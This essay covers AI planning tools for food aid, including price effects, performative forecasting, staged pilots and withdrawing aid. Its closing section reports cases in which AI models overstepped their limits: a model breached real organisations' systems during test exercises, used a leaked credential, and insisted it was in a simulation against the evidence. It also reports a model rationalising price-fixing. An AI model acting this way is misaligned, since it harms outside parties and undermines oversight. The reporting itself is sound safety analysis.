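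A planner also has to predict what the market will be like when the aid arrives. Food shipped from abroad took an average of 147 days to reach the African countries in GAO's 2009 audit, so the forecast has to look about five months ahead. At that speed, grain ordered at the start of December arrives in late April, when many farmers in southern Africa are harvesting maize. The planner must also know when farmers choose their crops and buy seed, because a low price can affect next year's harvest only if farmers see or expect it by then.

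### The World Food Programme's planning software

Aid agencies already plan shipments with software. The World Food Programme began developing a tool called Optimus in 2014 and had used it in 44 operations by April 2025. Optimus combines data such as the number of people to feed, transport routes and the nutritional value of foods. It suggests which foods to put in the ration, where to buy them and how to deliver them, within limits on time and money.

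*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) describes a model of this kind for the World Food Programme, and *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) reuses it with 25 foods. The model looks for the lowest total cost of buying and transporting food, subject to four main conditions:

- All the food that enters a transit point must leave it.
- Each destination must receive enough for its people. For example, 100,000 people who each eat 400 grams a day need 1,200 tonnes for 30 days.
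- The ration must contain enough of each nutrient.
- The ration must be palatable enough that people will want to eat it.

Nobody has a formula for palatability, so the researchers train a statistical model to estimate it and use the result as a constraint.

The model covers places, foods and nutrients, but not farmers, traders or households outside the programme. It includes the price the agency pays for food but leaves out how the agency's deliveries change the prices others pay. The World Food Programme's description of Optimus doesn't mention effects on local prices either. The software could therefore rank a harmful plan first, though the agency's staff may well catch it because the agency does separate market analysis.

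The reported benefits are mostly savings and better diets. Optimus cut the agency's costs in Haiti by $273,000. In Bangladesh, its analysis helped persuade donors to give refugees an extra $0.50 a month each so they could afford fortified cereals. A procurement officer in Madagascar said Optimus had helped show the benefits of buying locally, which cut delivery times by almost two months.

A newer tool, SCOUT, plans purchases and storage across many countries. According to the World Food Programme, it saved $2 million in 2024 and $4.2 million in 2025, and it cut emergency planning time from two weeks to one day. The agency thinks it could eventually save more than $25 million a year. But SCOUT covers the supply chain only as far as the receiving country, so it leaves out the stage where a disincentive effect would begin. The World Food Programme's *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers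 food assistance* lists prices among SCOUT's inputs, but only for deciding where and when to buy.

This focus on cost is understandable, since money saved on shipping can feed people. The agency's funding also fell from $14.2 billion in 2022 to $9.8 billion in 2024, according to the World Food Programme's *Strategic Evaluation of WFP's Supply Chain Strategic Roadmap (2022–2025)* (2025).

Even a planner that only minimized cost would have some reason to predict prices. Suppose it needs 1,000 tonnes of grain and can buy it for $200 a tonne in the isolated market or have it delivered from overseas for $215. If it treats the local price as fixed, it buys everything locally at a predicted cost of $200,000. But the purchase raises the price by 12.5%, so it pays $225,000, more than the $215,000 that overseas grain would have cost. The cheapest plan is to buy about 300 tonnes locally and import the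 rest.

A planner that gives food away has no such incentive, because it doesn't lose money when the local price falls. Its designers would have to add a limit, such as forbidding any plan likely to lower the price by more than 3% in an ordinary year. Under that limit, a planner that imported all its grain could give away about 340 tonnes in the isolated market, compared with nearly 2,500 in the connected one. If people in the isolated market needed the full 1,000 tonnes, the planner could import 540 and buy the other 460 locally, which would also keep the fall to 3%.

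A limit like this would be easy to add to the model, because the price formula is a simple proportion. Estimating the numbers in the formula would be much harder. The designers could train a statistical model on past deliveries and prices, as the researchers did for palatability. But donors send food where harvests have failed, which raises prices, so the statistical model might wrongly predict that food aid raises them.

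### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of a shortage leads people to act in ways that change the shortage. After a shortage was forecast in Malawi in 2002, so much maize came in from so many sources that the country ended up with too much. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. Their main example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it thinks is likely to default, which makes default more likely.

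In their framework, a forecasting model with settings θ produces a world D(θ), meaning the pattern of outcomes that follows once people act on its forecasts. The performative risk is the model's average loss in that world:

performative risk of θ = average of loss(outcome, θ), with outcomes drawn from D(θ)

The loss usually measures how wrong the forecast was, but it can include anything the designers want to avoid. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution. A stable point is a model that is already the best fit for the world it produces, so retraining it on new data changes nothing. An optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged in the world it would produce.

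Suppose an agency forecasts next year's grain shortage in a district before farmers plant, and promises to send that much grain. Without aid, the shortage would be 1,000 tonnes. Farmers expect the aid to lower prices, so they grow a quarter of a tonne less for each tonne promised, which is close to the response in the isolated market. After each harvest, the agency uses the shortage it has just seen as its next forecast.

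| Year | Forecast, and aid promised (tonnes) | Actual shortage (tonnes) | Harvest lost because of the aid (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,313 | 313 |
| 3 | 1,313 | 1,328 | 328 |
| Eventually | 1,333 | 1,333 | 333 |

The stable point is 1,333 tonnes. From then on, the forecast is exactly right every year, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the aid causes a quarter of the shortage.

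If the loss is the squared error of the forecast, 1,333 is also the optimal point. But suppose the designers want the district to need less aid, so they add 600 points to the loss for each tonne of shortage. The optimal forecast falls to 1,200 tonnes, which leads to a shortage of 1,300 tonnes and a loss of 790,000 points, compared with 800,000 at the old forecast. Retraining would not stay at 1,200, because the agency would see that it had forecast 100 tonnes too few and raise its next forecast. It would be treating the shortage as a fact about the district, when the shortage is partly a result of its own promises. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that an optimal model need not be the best fit for the world it produces.

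Also, "optimal" only means that the loss is as low as possible. In this example, the optimal plan leaves people 100 tonnes short of food to save 33 tonnes of local harvest. Few aid workers would accept that, and the fault would be in the 600 points, not the forecast.

A loss that measures only accuracy can still reward exaggerated forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the true chance. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. The exaggeration makes the coin slightly more predictable, which reduces the average squared error by more than the exaggeration adds. So a planner scored on the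 accuracy of its price forecasts could have a slight incentive to choose shipments that make prices easier to predict, whether or not those shipments help anyone.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable forecast if the loss has a suitable shape and the world does not react too strongly to the forecast. In the food aid example, it settles as long as each extra tonne of aid reduces the local harvest by less than a tonne. If each tonne reduced the harvest by 1.2 tonnes, the forecasts would rise without limit. If each tonne instead raised the harvest by a quarter of a tonne, the forecast would settle at 800 tonnes, below the original shortage. Economists still disagree about whether food aid usually raises or lowers harvests, so a planner could not safely assume either.

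Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal points lie close together under certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which a stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum, even though the optimum is easy to compute for anyone who knows how the world reacts, which the agency does not. A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), explains that one generally can't learn anything about how a model would perform from data collected under a different model. After ten years of sending about 1,333 tonnes, the agency still would not know what farmers would do if it promised 800.

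### Asking the people affected

People in a district may know things that price records don't show. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) suggests that an agent unaware of its side effects can learn about them from users' feedback or by exploring. Feedback is useful partly because some side effects are bad only if people mind them, and a designer may not know whether they do. When the agent cannot do its task without side effects, people also have to say how much they will tolerate.

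Giving feedback takes people's time, so researchers have since tried to learn more from each question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested an agent that learns from both explicit answers and indirect signals, and adapts its questions as it learns. The agent reduced side effects in four simulated settings, none of which resembled a food market.

Traders may be the most useful people to question before a delivery. A planner that does not know whether a market is isolated could ask a dozen of them where they buy their grain and whether they could sell it elsewhere. Their answers might narrow the forecast from a range of 1.2% to 8.75% to a figure near one end. But traders may have reasons to mislead an agency that is about to compete with them, so the planner would need to check their answers against prices or the number of trucks on the road.

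Objections that arrive after a delivery are harder to interpret. A farmer can report that the price of maize has fallen but often cannot tell whether aid or a good harvest caused it. The number of objections can also mislead. Levinsohn and McMillan estimated that cheaper wheat gave millions of Ethiopian households a small gain and cost a smaller number of sellers much more each. A planner that counted complaints might hear mostly from the sellers, who each had more at stake, even though the buyers would win a vote.

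Much of this research also assumes that the people giving feedback are the agent's users. In food aid, the obvious users are officials and recipients, but the people harmed may be in neither group. The Philippine families whose children became more stunted had incomes too high to qualify for the cash, so a survey of recipients would have missed them. Asking their mothers about the price of eggs might have revealed the problem years before researchers measured it.

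People can also reduce harm by changing the agent's surroundings. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) propose that the agent concentrate on its task while a person makes small changes that limit the damage without hindering that task. This reduced side effects in their tests, and they also studied whether people would be willing to make such changes.

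For food aid, the equivalent might be repairing a road before the grain arrives. If the repair raised the isolated market's trade response, *em*, from 0 to 1, the same delivery would lower the price there by 3.9% instead of 8.75%. Repairing a road is a substantial change, but it would also help the trucks get through.

### How far to trust the forecast

Economists' forecasts of aid's effects have been wrong in both directions. Levinsohn and McMillan simulated a large fall in Ethiopian wheat prices that later price studies did not find. A forecast based on studies showing that cash barely affects prices would have missed the harm in remote Philippine villages. Both errors came largely from misjudging how easily traders could bring in more food.

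Language models can now forecast the results of many economic experiments quite well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt gave several models the plans researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials, and had the models predict the size of each effect and give a range for it. The results came out only after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the internet.

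OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If annual incomes in a district typically differed from the average by $200, an error of that size would be about $11. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing zero. For five of the six models tested, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A planner could use the width of the ranges to decide which shipments to investigate first.

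But the models were predicting outcomes that researchers had already thought to measure. The rise in stunting among ineligible Philippine children was equivalent to about 0.24 standard deviations, more than four times GPT-6 Astra's median error. A model that accurate might well have predicted a harm of this size if someone had asked about those children. A planner would have to think of asking about them, which is harder. Language models may be good at this too, since they can list far more possible victims than a busy official would, but Vivalt did not test it.

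Vivalt's sample probably also favours the models. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans passed the checks for a matching, comparable result, and well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast. Many trials compare people who live near each other and share the same markets, so their results leave out most market-wide effects. A model could forecast such a trial perfectly and still miss how prices would change if a government extended the programme to the whole country.

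Simulating people one at a time has worked much less well. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) had GPT-4o and four open-weight models play the participants in vaccination trials. The models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, both as released and after extra training on related studies, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in size and even direction. Training on a pilot sample from the trial itself helped predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had recorded attitudes to vaccination, and a simple regression on the same answers did about as well there.

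GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might do better. But the paper's explanation is that a model can learn to reproduce outcomes without learning how an intervention changes them, which would still worry a food aid planner. An AI planner trained on Ethiopian records could describe the country's farmers very accurately and still predict poorly how they would respond to twice as much aid.

Choosing between plans adds another error. Suppose a planner considers twenty plans, each of which would actually cut farmers' incomes by 5%. Its forecasts are right on average but typically miss by two percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the plan with the smallest forecast loss will appear to cut incomes by only about 1.3%. If the planner chooses that plan, farmers will lose almost four times as much as it predicted. The error grows with the number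 of plans considered. The planner can correct for it by adjusting the winning forecast towards the average, or by making a fresh forecast for the chosen plan using different data.

### Who checks the forecast

Someone with no stake in a plan should check its forecast. American food aid often lacked this check because the organisations that wanted the food wrote the market analyses. AI developers have a similar problem when they assess the risks of their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment, or behaviour its developers did not intend, is low. The report lists ways this assessment might be wrong and includes Claude's review of it.

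METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

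The same distinction would be useful in food aid. An assessor might agree that a 100-tonne shipment is safe because it is small, while thinking the market analysis behind it is poor. That approval should not carry over to a 10,000-tonne shipment, but an official who saw only the word "safe" might not realise this.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

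METR later got much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from AI systems speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Readers could check less of the reasoning this time. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing.

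SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such reviews are a weak check because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to AI companies, some of whose employees work in the same building as METR. METR acknowledges the ties, but its willingness to publish unwelcome conclusions is evidence against the claim that it is too close to Anthropic to be useful. The objection about authority remains, because an outside reviewer can tell the public that an assessment is weak and still be unable to stop anything.

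A reviewer of a food aid planner could start by comparing the planner's forecasts for earlier shipments with the prices and harvests that followed. A poor match would be a clear warning, but a good match would be less reassuring, because a forecast can be exactly right even when the aid itself causes part of the shortage. The reviewer would also need to know what would have happened under the plans the agency rejected, and the only direct way to find out is to try some of them somewhere.

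## Testing at small scale, expanding and withdrawing

Staged deployment seems to need less foresight than a forecast or an impact penalty, because the planner can watch what happens in a few places before expanding the plan. But a small trial of food aid can look harmless only because it is small.

### Why a small pilot can miss the harm

Suppose an agency tests a programme by giving 20 tonnes of maize to about a hundred families in the isolated market from earlier examples, which handles 10,000 tonnes. The price formula gives a fall of 0.175%, or 35 cents on a $200 tonne. Nobody would notice, because prices move far more than that between the harvest and the lean months. The full programme of 1,000 tonnes would lower the price by 8.75%.

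Repeating the pilot in more places hardly helps. Suppose that, after adjusting for the season, prices in similar markets still typically vary by 10% for unrelated reasons. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 0.175%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 51,000 markets with the pilot and as many without it. They would need only about 21 of each if the fall were 8.75%.

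Comparing recipients with their neighbours would be no better, since both face the same lower price.

The agency could instead measure the effect of a medium-sized delivery and extrapolate to a larger one. That works if the price falls in proportion to the aid. But traders offset aid by bringing in less food, and they can cut only as much as they normally bring in, so several stages could go well before one goes badly.

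A pilot can also mislead because it is temporary. Farmers who know that free maize will stop after one season have little reason to change crops. To learn how they respond to yearly deliveries, the agency would have to promise several years of deliveries in the pilot districts.

### Testing on whole markets

*Experimentation at Scale* (Muralidharan and Niehaus, 2017) reviewed 15 years of randomised trials in developing countries and found that most drew their participants from a small population, treated few people, and randomised small units, such as households. The size of the unit matters most for prices. If researchers randomise whole markets, they can compare markets that have the programme with markets that don't, and the results include everyone in those markets, whether or not they are recipients.

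Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of people who receive aid. If families without aid do worse where more of their neighbours receive it, the programme is probably harming them.

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) used this approach in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers divided 653 villages into 68 groups of neighbouring villages. In 33 randomly chosen groups, two-thirds of the villages received money, and in the other 35, one-third did. In the villages that received money, every household with a thatched roof qualified, about a third of the total. At the programme's peak, a year's payments equalled about 16% of those villages' output.

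Every month for at least two years, surveyors recorded the prices of 70 products in all 61 local markets. The payments raised prices by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Families that received nothing also gained, with spending 13% higher a year and a half after the payments began, mostly because they earned more in wages.

Egger and colleagues found almost no difference in business revenue between villages that received money and villages that did not. When they allowed for money spent in nearby villages, they found that revenue had risen by about 65% in the villages that received money and 48% in the others. People had shopped across village boundaries, so the villages that received no money had benefited too. If a food programme lowered prices in neighbouring villages, a simple comparison could hide the harm in the same way.

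Egger and colleagues also estimated that each dollar given raised total local output by about $2.50. The standard error of this multiplier was 1.39, so the true multiplier could be below 1.

The researchers suggest that prices in Kenya stayed stable because many businesses had spare capacity. A typical shop or workshop served about two customers an hour, and a miller waiting for customers can grind more grain without charging more. A main road also runs through the area. In remote Philippine villages, by contrast, cash raised the price of eggs because hens could not lay more to meet the extra demand. Prices in Kenya rose slightly more in isolated markets, but still by only about 0.2%.

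The trial has some limits as evidence for a planner. It tested a single round of cash, not yearly deliveries of food. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board. The trial also compared places that received more money with places that received less, so it would miss an effect that spread evenly across the region.

### A staged plan

Suppose an agency is considering yearly deliveries of 1,000 tonnes to each of 200 isolated markets that are poor but not in crisis. A staged plan could work like this:

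1. The agency picks 50 markets and randomly chooses 25 of them to receive the full 1,000 tonnes. A small first step should mean fewer markets, not a smaller delivery to each, because a small delivery would not show what the full one does.
2. Surveyors track the prices of the donated food, its close substitutes and perishable foods such as eggs. They interview families with and without rations, and they keep interviewing farmers who give up the crop. They also check neighbouring markets, in case traders carry the effect there.
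3. Before the first delivery, the agency publishes the results that would lead it to expand, pause or stop. For example, it might expand only if the price falls by less than 3% and farmers plant nearly as much as before.
4. A body that gains nothing from the shipments decides whether those conditions hold. The programme cannot grow without its approval, and neither the agency nor its AI planner can overrule it.
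5. The agency waits until farmers have had time to respond, which takes at least one planting season, before it moves to the next stage.

The third step is easy to get wrong. With 25 markets in each group and the same 10% variation as before, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. If the true fall in price were 5%, the usual statistical test would miss it more than half the time. If an agency expanded whenever it found "no significant effect", it would therefore often expand a harmful programme. It would be safer to expand only if the whole margin of error lies within the 3% limit, which would be evidence that the fall is small. But the agency would need about 85 markets in each group just to narrow the margin to 3 points. If it can't test that many, it needs better price records or has to admit that it is accepting a larger risk.

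Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each monthly check has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A single bad month should therefore lead to a pause and an investigation, and the final decision should use all the data.

The fourth step addresses a weakness in the American checks, which left USAID free to exceed its own contractor's limits.

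The biggest drawback of testing in stages is the wait. Farmers in much of southern Africa plant maize around November and harvest it from about April. If food arrives in January 2027, prices may respond within weeks, but the agency cannot see a change in planting until that November or in the harvest until about May 2028. Three stages of 16 months each would take four years. Even 16 months could be too short, since Malawi's maize harvest rose in the first year after its oversupply and fell only in the second. The agency also cannot assume that a fall in prices will fade while it waits, because in Mexico the price gap was no smaller where deliveries had gone on longest.

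### When people cannot wait

In a famine, this plan would be indefensible. At 400 grams a day, 1,000 tonnes feeds about 28,000 people for three months, so leaving 25 markets without food for comparison would withhold it from about 700,000 people, and no agency could later compensate those who starved. In an ordinary year, the same delivery would cost farmers in the isolated market about $220,000 in lost sales, or $8 for each person fed. That loss is serious for the farmers, but an agency could compensate them later.

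Losing food aid harms people quickly. According to the World Food Programme's *A lifeline at risk* (2025), more than a million refugees in Uganda lost their food assistance in 2025. Among those cut off, a standard score of how much food people eat and how varied it is fell by 20%. The agency was seeking funds at the time and had reason to stress such figures, but they come from surveys of the refugees.

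In an emergency, an agency should therefore deliver food first and study the effects as it goes. It can still set rules in advance to keep an emergency programme from becoming permanent without ever passing a test. It could define an emergency by measured hunger or by a price far above normal for the season, and end the exemption from testing first at the next good harvest unless someone renews it.

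Shortages sometimes make a fair comparison possible. In June and July 2025, the World Food Programme could reach only about 4% of the 9.5 million Afghans who faced crisis levels of hunger or worse. When an agency cannot serve everyone at once, it can randomise the order among districts in equal need, much as the Kenyan researchers did with villages receiving money. This changes which districts get food first but does not slow the aid overall. It would be wrong to randomise between a starving district and one that is merely poor.

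The World Food Programme also warns that very thin coverage creates tension within communities, and suggests a minimum level of aid below which agencies should not assist. This is another reason to begin with full deliveries to a few places. A token ration for everyone would reveal little about prices and might still cause resentment.

### Stopping is also an intervention

A plan has to specify how to stop aid as well as when. If the agency in the isolated market stopped delivering its 1,000 tonnes all at once, the price would rise by about 14%, because farmers cannot grow more until the next harvest. It would then settle about 9% above its old level. If the agency instead cut deliveries by 250 tonnes a year and announced each cut before planting, the price would never rise more than about 10% above its old level. Net sellers would gain in either case, but poor families would lose their rations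 and pay more for the rest of their food.

The United States gave no such notice when the State Department ordered all USAID-funded work to stop on 28 January 2025. By mid-March, the department had cancelled about 83% of the agency's programmes. *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown* (Nicolini and Sabatini, 2026) compares places in Africa before and after the order, contrasting those that had received a lot of USAID money between 2017 and 2020 with others in the same countries that had received less.

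Their first measure was the brightness of night-time light in satellite images, a common stand-in for economic activity. Within a kilometre of a project site with average funding, light was about 6% dimmer than they would expect without the shutdown. They convert this into a loss of about 1.4 percentage points of economic growth a year. The effect faded with distance, and they could no longer detect it when they measured the whole area within 25 kilometres.

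The 6% figure compares an average site with a hypothetical one that had no funding. The difference between real sites is smaller, with those near the top of the funding range becoming about 2.3% dimmer than the middle site. The fall was also concentrated in places that were already bright, so part of it may just be offices and warehouses closing. The effect disappeared when Nicolini and Sabatini looked at whole regions with their strictest controls, but the effect close to project sites remained under similar controls.

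Their second measure was hunger, as rated by the panels of experts who classify food crises. They estimate that in September 2025, the shutdown had left 2.7 million more people in crisis or worse, including 1.6 million in an emergency, out of about 400 million in the areas they counted. The effect grew in the second six months, probably because aid organisations had at first been handing out food they already had in store. An official who reviewed the shutdown after three months could have concluded that it had done little harm.

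The hunger estimate depends heavily on six countries with active conflicts. When Nicolini and Sabatini left them out, the estimated effect of losing humanitarian aid on emergency-level hunger fell by about four-fifths and could have been due to chance. Aid may matter most in such countries, but fighting could also have caused some of the hunger that they attribute to the shutdown.

The shutdown may also have caused some of the fighting. Austin Wright, a data scientist, told Michigan Public (2026) that aid can either increase or reduce violence. It provides jobs, which give people less reason to fight, but it also brings in supplies and roads worth fighting over. Wright worked on *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026), a study of 870 African regions published in *Science*. According to Grist, the researchers found that in regions with a history of high USAID funding,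 conflict rose by 12.3% in roughly the ten months after the shutdown. Battles rose by 7.3%, protests and riots by 6.8%, and deaths in battle by 9.3%.

The increase was smaller in countries with stronger limits on executive power. Wright's university, the University of Chicago Harris School, notes that the study does not measure what led to each violent event or whether American aid was worthwhile in the long run.

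Zia Mehrabi, a food security researcher who reanalysed the data, told Grist that he was unconvinced because he thinks ten months is too short and the study does not separate the closure of USAID from other American cuts made at the same time. Wright accepts that the period is short and the funding data old, but says the team tested how much these problems mattered. Nicolini and Sabatini used the same funding data, so the two studies do not fully confirm each other. If USAID had moved its projects after 2020, both would have misjudged which places lost the most.

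LISER, a Luxembourg research institute, concludes that managed withdrawals could avoid some of the harm. This is plausible, and the simple price example supports it, but neither study could measure how much a gradual withdrawal would have helped, because every place they covered lost its aid suddenly.

The price formula predicts that prices rise when free food is withdrawn, but it omits the wages and cash that often arrive with aid. When those stop too, people have less to spend. Afghan traders told the World Food Programme that they had lost 25–50% of their turnover after distributions stopped. In another region, shops had full shelves and few customers, and prices were falling.

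The shutdown also made its own effects harder to measure. Chelsea Marcho, a former USAID official, told Grist that the agency had paid for much of the data collection in the hungriest countries. An agency that plans to withdraw should therefore keep paying for monitoring after the last delivery, for at least as long as it would wait between stages.

An AI planner would need the same care, since a penalty measured against inaction may not stop it from abruptly abandoning a district. Its overseers could make a similar mistake by switching it off too quickly. If the planner schedules the trucks, food deliveries may stop, so someone needs a plan to keep them going without it.

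### How AI companies stage releases

AI companies already release some models in stages, though for different reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their own software, because the model was skilled at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding them (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

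This resembles a staged aid programme in one useful way, because the first users could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. It differs in that Anthropic chose organisations that could use the model for defence. That choice was sensible, but their experience is limited evidence of what the general public would do with the model.

Companies also test models before release, and these tests are safe only if they are closed off from outside systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and explains what went wrong. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly and left the internet accessible.

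In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the record to make this evidence clearer, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

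Anthropic's earlier tests had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 test records. Anthropic found no other case as bad in a wider search of 481 million records.

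Tests that deliberately allow internet access can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems.

Food aid can leak out of a pilot too. If traders carry free maize from a test market to a comparison market, prices fall in both, so the difference between them understates the harm. The Kenyan researchers expected money to cross village boundaries and designed their trial to measure it, whereas Anthropic's partner assumed that its boundary was closed. Anyone running a staged test should check for leaks before and throughout the test.

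These tests and releases mostly measure what a model can do, how often it misbehaves and whether safeguards stop it. None of the stages described here measured effects on prices, wages or businesses that do not use the model. The incident tests came closest to measuring outside harm, but they counted damage to particular computer systems, and each involved one copy of a model working alone.

In another of Anthropic's tests, a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. The result is a warning about the model's conduct, but researchers can't learn from it what would happen to customers if most shops in a town let such models set their prices. To find out, they could borrow the Kenyan design. They could randomly choose which towns have a third of their shops use the model and which have two-thirds, include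 some towns where no shops use it, and record what everyone pays, including customers of the shops without it.
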